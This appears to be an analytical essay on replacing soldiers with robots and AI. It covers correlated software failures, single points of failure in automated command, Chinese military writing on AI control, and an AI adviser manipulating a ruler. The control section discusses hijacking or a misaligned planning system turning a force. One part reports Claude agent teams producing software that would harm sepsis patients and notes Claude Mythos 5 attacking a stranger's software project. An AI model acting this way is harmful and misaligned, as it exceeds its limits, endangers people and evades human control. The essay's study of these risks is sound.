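The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some delayed responses added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and suspended the service.

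The confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts, but it caused trouble when a large fleet met the same unusual condition at once and every car needed the same help. Something similar could happen to the ruler's robots. Suppose there are 1,000 robots and 20 operators, and each operator answers one question a minute, for a total of 1,200 an hour. The operators can keep up if each robot asks one question an hour. But if the street lights go out and each robot needs an answer after every six minutes of work, it will get one only every 50 minutes and stand still for 44 of them.

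Waymo responded with an update that gives every car more information about power cuts. Because the cars share software, one correction can fix the whole fleet, but it fixes only the condition that has already caused trouble. In November 2026, several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo announced that it would stop all rides in the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). A taxi company can sensibly park its fleet whenever conditions look strange, but a ruler who did the same during an uprising would have no robots to use against it.

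A correction sent to many machines can also introduce a shared fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The customers had bought their computers from many manufacturers and ran them separately, but all of them had installed the same program to keep hackers out. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand because the machines crashed before they could receive the correction.

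The outage combined the two weaknesses. One company could change millions of machines at once, and the machines all reacted in the same way. The ruler could protect himself by sending each update to ten robots first, then to 100, and then to the rest. But if the update fixes a security flaw that hackers are already using, most of his robots stay open to attack while he waits.

### Why variety is hard to get

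The ruler could try to avoid shared faults by giving his robots different software. Engineers do something similar in *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

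*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

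Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, so even people who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes in the same difficult places.

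Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment involved. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

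Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points lie almost in a line.

Variety still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models in which a vote among five programs gave less than half the benefit that independence would have given.

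These programs had exact specifications, whereas robots in a crowd would have to judge what people are about to do. Language models seem to share errors of judgement too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

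A standard formula shows what this costs. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The ruler would therefore gain little by asking a second and third model whether the crowd is about to turn violent.

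Newer models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found that capability makes models err alike, but found no such effect from sharing a developer. In its simulated financial markets, two capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The studies tested models on different tasks, so both could be right. If capability matters most, a ruler who buys the best model from each of three suppliers may get less variety than he expects.

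Models may also share weaknesses that an attacker can use. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that developers use overlapping training data and similar designs, and often train open models on the output of a few leading ones. It proposes judging the variety among models by how much their weaknesses differ, rather than by how they were built. A ruler could apply this by having his engineers test whether a trick that fools one supplier's robots also fools the others'.

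### Mixing models or letting them vote

If the ruler manages to get three models with different faults, he could install each in a third of his robots, or install all three in every robot and have them vote. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that combining varied algorithms into one system can work at least as well as using them separately, and often better. They were writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, where a combined system replaces many separate ones.

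Suppose each of three models has a 1 percent chance of failing in the conditions on the day, independently of the others. If each model runs a third of the robots, the ruler has about a 3 percent chance of losing at least a third of them, but only a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. If all three models run in every robot and decide by majority vote, he has about a 0.03 percent chance of losing all the robots and otherwise loses none.

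Voting is therefore much better if he needs nearly every robot to clear the square, but separate models are better if he mainly fears losing them all, since a third of the robots might be enough to hold the palace. With voting, every robot would also contain the same vote-counting program, and a fault in it could stop them all.

### Whether soldiers fail separately

Soldiers don't fail independently either. Refusals spread when soldiers see others refuse or expect them to, and a whole army may learn at once that the ruler has stopped paying wages. A fair comparison with robots that share a flaw therefore shouldn't assume that each soldier decides independently.

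A ruler should compare soldiers and robots by the chance that most of the force fails at once, whatever the cause. If he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a mutiny will spread through the army when he orders it to fire, and a 1 percent chance that a shared fault will stop all his robots, he should prefer the robots, even though they are identical.

A mutiny usually takes hours or days to spread, which gives the ruler time to pay his soldiers or separate the battalions. Soldiers also differ, so some may stay with him after most have left. By contrast, a bad update can stop every robot within a minute, and an enemy who knows of a shared flaw can wait for the worst moment to use it. But a shared flaw is easier to repair than a mutinous army.

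Human officers might protect a force against shared errors if they judge the situation for themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that this protection is weakening. They argue that people who work with AI tend to defer to it, and that sharing models makes people think more alike, so they notice less of what the models miss. If all 110 of the ruler's commanders and squad leaders ask the same model whether the crowd is armed, he gets little more than one independent opinion.

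### How automation concentrates control

A shared fault can make 1,000 robots fail together by accident. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) focuses more on how someone could turn them all at once.

In a human army, he argues, subordinates normally obey orders from above but keep a little independence. They may question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it doesn't fit what they can see, or if it is reckless or plainly illegal. A corrupt or mistaken order from the top can therefore stall on its way down.

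Automation removes this independence one level at a time. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement that the U.S. Air Force is developing, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones that replace pilots who might have hesitated. At the next level, a lead drone receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides the work among the swarm. Armies could in principle automate the levels above that too, until one person commands a network of machines that pass on every order faithfully.

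Torges expects such a force to be extraordinarily fast and coherent, but nothing down the chain of command would resist a corrupted order. The danger begins well before the last human officer leaves, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. To win over more than half of the ruler's human force, a plotter would need at least six of the ten company commanders, and their soldiers might still refuse. If one planning system directs all the robots, the plotter would need to take control of only that system.

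This concentration creates three risks. A foreign enemy could hack the planning system. An insider could use lawful control of the force to stage a coup, and in a fully automated army the only insider left might be the ruler. A misaligned planning system could make a catastrophic mistake or use its position against the government.

Torges draws three safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons, which also give a few people enormous power. One is *integrity of command*, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. This relies on cryptographic signatures and on protecting the systems that carry the orders. Another is *containment*, which means that losing one part of the command network doesn't mean losing the whole force. Designers achieve this by limiting how many units each part can reach and by making sure the parts don't all share the same vulnerability.

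Dividing 1,000 robots equally among ten planning systems would limit how many an enemy could seize by taking over one system. If each system independently has a 1 percent chance of falling into enemy hands, the ruler has nearly a 10 percent chance of losing at least one, but only about a one in five billion chance of losing six or more. If all ten run the same model and can fall to the same trick, he has a 1 percent chance of losing everything, as he would with a single system. Dividing command therefore gives little protection without some variety in the software.

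The remaining safeguard, *soundness of command*, applies to the order itself, because a genuine order from the ruler could still be criminal or insane. Designers can require a second person to agree before the force acts, or let lower units refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and misaligned machines. They often resist soundness because it limits what they can order, and it usually can't be imposed without their agreement. In American nuclear practice, for example, the two-person rule binds missile crews but not the president.

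Commanders may like containment less than Torges suggests. He argues that competition pushes states to integrate their forces, because an integrated force is faster and cheaper. Ten separate planners would have to coordinate, and a general facing a faster enemy might want to merge them. Soundness may also be of some use to rulers, since requiring a second signature protects them against a thief who has stolen one key.

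Even if designers built robots to refuse illegal orders, their refusals would be a weaker check than refusals by soldiers. When a ruler gives an illegal order to 1,000 soldiers, some may see through his excuse. If the robots all run the same model, an excuse that works on one will probably work on all of them.

### Can AI agents check one another?

A ruler who doesn't want people in the chain of command might have AI agents watch each other instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as a single agent. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

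In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers.

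When Claude Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases its software caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The drop was about 35 points for two less capable models and 5 or less for two others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and solo results of the five models, at 3 points. A commander who had tested one agent, or a team on a different task, could not have predicted from those tests how the sepsis team would behave.

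Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in human bystanders who leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole and to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix the software. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

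The same thing could happen in the square. One group of robots pushes people out of the northern street while another pushes them out of the southern one. Each group does its job well, but the crowd gets crushed in the middle because no robot was assigned to check where everyone was going. The agents' reluctance to step outside their tasks can also be useful. Claude Mythos 5 stepped outside its task when it attacked a stranger's software project, and a ruler would not want 1,000 robots that each rewrote the plan whenever they disagreed with it.

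Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

A safety agent with authority over all 1,000 robots could see the crush coming and redirect them, but it would also be a single point of failure, because anyone who captured it could redirect them too. If it runs on the same model as the robots, it may also overlook the same dangers. The ruler could limit it to stopping the robots, so that anyone who captured it could halt the force but not turn it against him. However, the safety agents in the experiment had much wider powers, so one that can only stop the robots might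 not work as well.

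## What authoritarian militaries say about controlling AI

Rulers who fear their own officers have the most to gain from obedient machines, but they would still have to trust them. China offers the best public evidence of whether such rulers trust AI, because its armed forces have published so much about it, including thousands of requests to buy it. These publications show what the army allows in print and what it is trying to get, but not what China's leader, Xi Jinping, privately thinks.

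### The Party's army

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party. In 1938 Mao Zedong set the principle that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The Party still claims absolute leadership of the army, partly to address the guardianship dilemma. Political officers serve alongside commanders to enforce this leadership, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, heads the PLA.

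Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, argues that the Party's absolute leadership of the military is hard to reconcile with autonomous weapons. In PLA writing, soldiers behave ethically by following the Party's guidance. They learn it from slogans, courses and stories of selfless soldiers such as Lei Feng, none of which work on a drone. The operator of an autonomous weapon also has to hand control to its software at some point, which Metcalf says PLA doctrine did not accept.

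Chinese military writers have disagreed publicly about controlling AI. In a 2021 column in the army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, one writer predicted that unmanned machines would eventually do nearly all the fighting. Another replied that humans must keep the "right to fire". Metcalf took this exchange as a sign that the army, and probably the Party, had not yet decided. In 2019, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had listed the risk that a superintelligent AI would enslave humanity.

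Metcalf had only a handful of PLA sources, and none mentioned the Party when discussing AI. He suggests that the writers may have taken the Party's role for granted. The conflict between autonomy and Party control is therefore mostly his own inference from doctrine, though a reasonable one. He still expected the army to adopt fully autonomous weapons once it had worked out how to control them.

### What the army's newspaper prints

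For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) collected over 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He searched their full text for phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

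Much of this rise came from the paper printing more about AI. The number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share that asserted the commander's authority grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. But the paper's writers have kept repeating the message throughout the AI boom, which is enough to support Lim's argument.

Authoritarian militaries usually give the same reason for keeping humans in command, that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This resembles Veitch's point that no regime can punish a machine. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a book review in Philosophy Now, makes the same point: "You can't send an AI to the gulag."

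The writers rarely mention Party control. They defend human command in terms of commanders and battlefields more than 20 times as often as in terms of the Party. Lim warns against concluding that the army worries about AI for purely professional reasons, because professional duty and Party control overlap in the PLA. Officers who insist that nobody can replace a commander are also defending their own standing against both politicians and algorithms.

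His keyword search counts phrases without judging what a writer meant by them, so it could count an article that quoted a phrase to question it. Because the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission and prints nothing without authorisation, the counts are good evidence of the army's official position, but they can't show what its officers believe. If a subject never appears, the army may have overlooked it or forbidden it.

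### What the army is trying to buy

*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Georgetown University researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, examines thousands of PLA procurement requests. It argues that China's leaders do not trust the army's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". If this is right, the newspaper has been defending commanders whom the leadership hopes to bypass.

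*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a longer report on more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, describes a lack of trust in officers' decision-making skills, which is a different worry from mutiny. A ruler who thinks his officers are slow or inexperienced wants software that advises them. He would want to do without them if he expected them to betray him.

In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. She notes, however, that Chinese researchers themselves expect such command systems only in the distant future.

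Some of the requests could help with either problem. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which would let a few people do the work of many crews. Another was for software to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, though it was unclear whether those people were soldiers. The requests show only what the army wanted. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which ones produced anything the army now uses, and many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

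Xi's treatment of his generals is stronger evidence that he distrusts them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported in September that the Party had since expelled both men. By August only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained on the commission, which normally has seven members. Zhang Shengmin had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key posts were permanently filled.

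Nobody outside the leadership knows for certain why Zhang Youxia and Liu were removed. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI have the same origin, since Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes machines will make up for the loss. But the Party still tries to make its officers loyal. In June Zhang Shengmin praised a new course that he said had sharpened officers' ideological transformation, according to *Top PLA graft-buster urges more loyalty, 'political rectification'* (Zhang, 2026).

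The PLA Daily and the procurement requests contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose the ruler who wants his square cleared gives each of his ten company commanders an AI-written plan and 20 seconds to approve it. The commanders keep the final authority, as the newspaper demands, but the AI makes nearly all the decisions. An army can therefore keep promising that commanders have the final authority while they decide less and less.

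CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit how well it uses AI planning software. An officer who expects trouble for acting without instructions may wait for orders from headquarters, however quickly the software produces a plan.

### Reports from frightened officers

Purges also affect what an AI learns. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that his unit is ready for war, whether or not it is. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) likewise describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership. Rulers had this problem before computers, but Lim points out that false reports now also become training data and inputs for the AI meant to correct human misjudgement.

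Suppose the ruler keeps his 1,000 robots in ten depots of 100, and 80 in each depot work. The officers in charge fear arrest, so each reports that 95 work. An AI planner then assigns 950 robots to the streets around the square, and 150 never arrive. If the officers were honest but careless, some would report too many and others too few, and most of the errors would cancel out. Frightened officers all report too many, so adding more depots would not help.

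False reports do more damage if the AI learns from them which tactics work. Suppose the army tests two ways of clearing a square in 50 exercises each. One succeeds 40 times and the other 20 times, but the officers report 48 successes for each. The reports don't show which method works better, so an AI trained on them may recommend the one that usually fails.

According to Lim, this problem affects software that relies on what people report, such as planning tools that use readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. Software that learns mainly from sensor data, such as programs that recognise targets in pictures or track submarines, is much less exposed because false readiness reports are not among its main inputs.

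This distinction partly favours machine forces. A robot can record its own battery level and faults, and it doesn't fear arrest, so the planner could find the 200 broken robots without asking the depot officers. But the ruler would still need people to tell him which district is angry or which general is plotting, and technicians who fear him could falsify repair records. A half-automated army may have the weaknesses of both human and machine forces, because its software would make plans using information from frightened people.

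Chinese military writers know that AI trained on bad data performs badly. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality of its data, and one article warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at less important targets. The paper also discusses lying more often than before, using the term for fabricated data six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article connecting officers' fear of purges to the data that military AI learns from.

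The army's leaders know about the false reports. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Perhaps nobody is allowed to write that Xi's own campaign encourages officers to lie, or perhaps officers have not made the connection. Lim leaves the question open, but argues that an army can hardly correct a problem through public debate if nobody is allowed to name it. The lying is well documented, but its effect on AI is still an inference, because Lim gives no example of a Chinese military AI that went wrong due to a false report.

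Even honest Chinese officers would have trouble supplying good data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) studies Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Their writers complained that the army kept some of its data on paper and had not fought a war in over four decades. They also worried that exercises were too unlike combat for an AI to learn from. Much may have changed since then, but China has not gained data from a major war.

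### When officials choose the numbers

Police forces have more experience of this problem than armies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), a Journal of Democracy article, describes how local officials in China adjust their figures to what Beijing wants. Officials underreport unrest when their superiors demand stability, and exaggerate threats to look diligent when their superiors demand vigilance. Software then turns these figures into precise-looking scores, which a leader may mistake for knowledge. Frightened citizens also pretend to be loyal, so the software learns from their pretence as well.

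Anastasopoulos and Lian call their main argument the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Police software, like the robots' weapons detector, needs a threshold, and adjusting it to reduce false alarms means missing more threats, and vice versa. They add that the threshold keeps shifting for political reasons, because officials tighten controls at sensitive moments, the public reacts, and the leadership abruptly loosens them. China did this in December 2022, when it abandoned most of its strict Covid controls within weeks of nationwide protests.

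They rightly argue that better AI can never remove this dilemma, but they understate how much it could help. If the detector in the square had wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of unarmed people, it would have stopped about 100 of them, few enough for the police to check by hand, instead of nearly 10,000. But greater accuracy does not help if the officials who supply the data are lying.

Officials can also use the system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, a coloured code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel. Beijing had introduced the codes to control a disease, but they worked reliably for whoever could change them. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

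AI is still useful to a police state. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. The surveillance system in Moscow's subway, for example, identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. But identifying people is easier than stopping a crowd. Although Iran's government had invested heavily in AI surveillance, it still relied on live ammunition and foreign militias when millions of Iranians protested in January 2026. The militias' members presumably had few relatives in the crowd.

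### An adviser with one person to persuade

In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its human masters, but in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview about his book *Nexus*, he warned dictators not to rush to embrace it. He argues that autocrats have always had most to fear from powerful subordinates. Generals, governors and relatives overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution. In his view, a dictator who brings advanced AI into his government acquires a subordinate more capable than any general.

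Harari also argues that an AI would have to win over fewer people to take power in a dictatorship, because whoever controls the ruler controls the state. In a democracy, courts, companies, newspapers and elected bodies make their own decisions, so manipulating one person achieves relatively little. He adds that autocrats tend to be paranoid, and that for an AI to manipulate one would be "like stealing candy from a baby". In a passage from *Nexus* that Newwz Space reproduces, he suggests that an AI could most easily seize power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

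This happened to the emperor Tiberius. He withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26, leaving Sejanus, the commander of his guard, with great influence over what he heard from Rome. Sejanus used that influence against his rivals for years. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia finally exposed Sejanus in a letter that a trusted slave carried to Capri. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31.

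Harari's Roman history leaves out mass protest, a danger modern dictators face. Protests helped bring down the rulers of East Germany in 1989 and of Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. A dictator might therefore accept some risk from an AI adviser if it protected him from protesters.

An AI adviser would also need a reason to manipulate the leader. It might have learned the wrong aim in training or be secretly loyal to somebody else. It might also mislead him without planning to. If its developers trained it to please, it could tell him what he wants to hear, as his frightened officers do.

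The other obstacle is trust. Harari himself says that the only thing missing for an algorithm to take over an authoritarian regime is enough trust in it among those at the top. Chinese experts have given their leaders reasons to withhold that trust. Those in Bresnick's 2024 study doubted that people could fully control military AI, and feared that enemies might tamper with its training data or take it over. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 newer and older articles, along with public statements by senior officers, and found that many decision-makers were starting to recognise that integrating AI might create weaknesses for enemies to exploit.

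Suspicion is only a partial defence, though. A paranoid ruler may refuse to let an AI command his army but still read its warnings about his generals. If the AI reports that a loyal general has been meeting foreigners, the ruler may remove him even if he doesn't trust the AI much, because the report fits what he already fears. Anyone able to alter the scores could use software like the website-scoring system in the PLA's requests in this way.

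A ruler would be safer if he shared decisions with other people. Suppose an AI adviser has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one leader to give a disastrous order. If a majority of a seven-member commission had to agree, and the members judged independently, the chance of the order would fall to about 13 percent. If all seven read the same AI's briefings, they could make the same mistake, and the chance would rise back towards 30 percent.

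China has been moving towards decisions by one man. Lim writes that operational authority now runs through Xi and his personal staff, under what the Party calls the Chairman Responsibility System. This makes Harari's warning more relevant to China than it would be if the commission worked as a committee. But Xi's staff, other Party leaders and rival sources of intelligence could still expose a manipulative adviser.

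### Human control in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Xi called on the United States and China to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Xi and President Trump had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

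Xi's call is weak evidence of new caution, because the PLA Daily has printed much the same thing since 2018. It also doesn't specify how much the human has to do, so a company commander who approves an AI's plan in 20 seconds would count as having taken part in the decision.

"Human control" also doesn't specify which human should have control, so the term would still apply if a general stole the ruler's keys. The Party's claim to absolute leadership is much stricter, because it requires the army to obey only the Party. Xi could keep a promise of human control without sharing that control with the rest of the Party.
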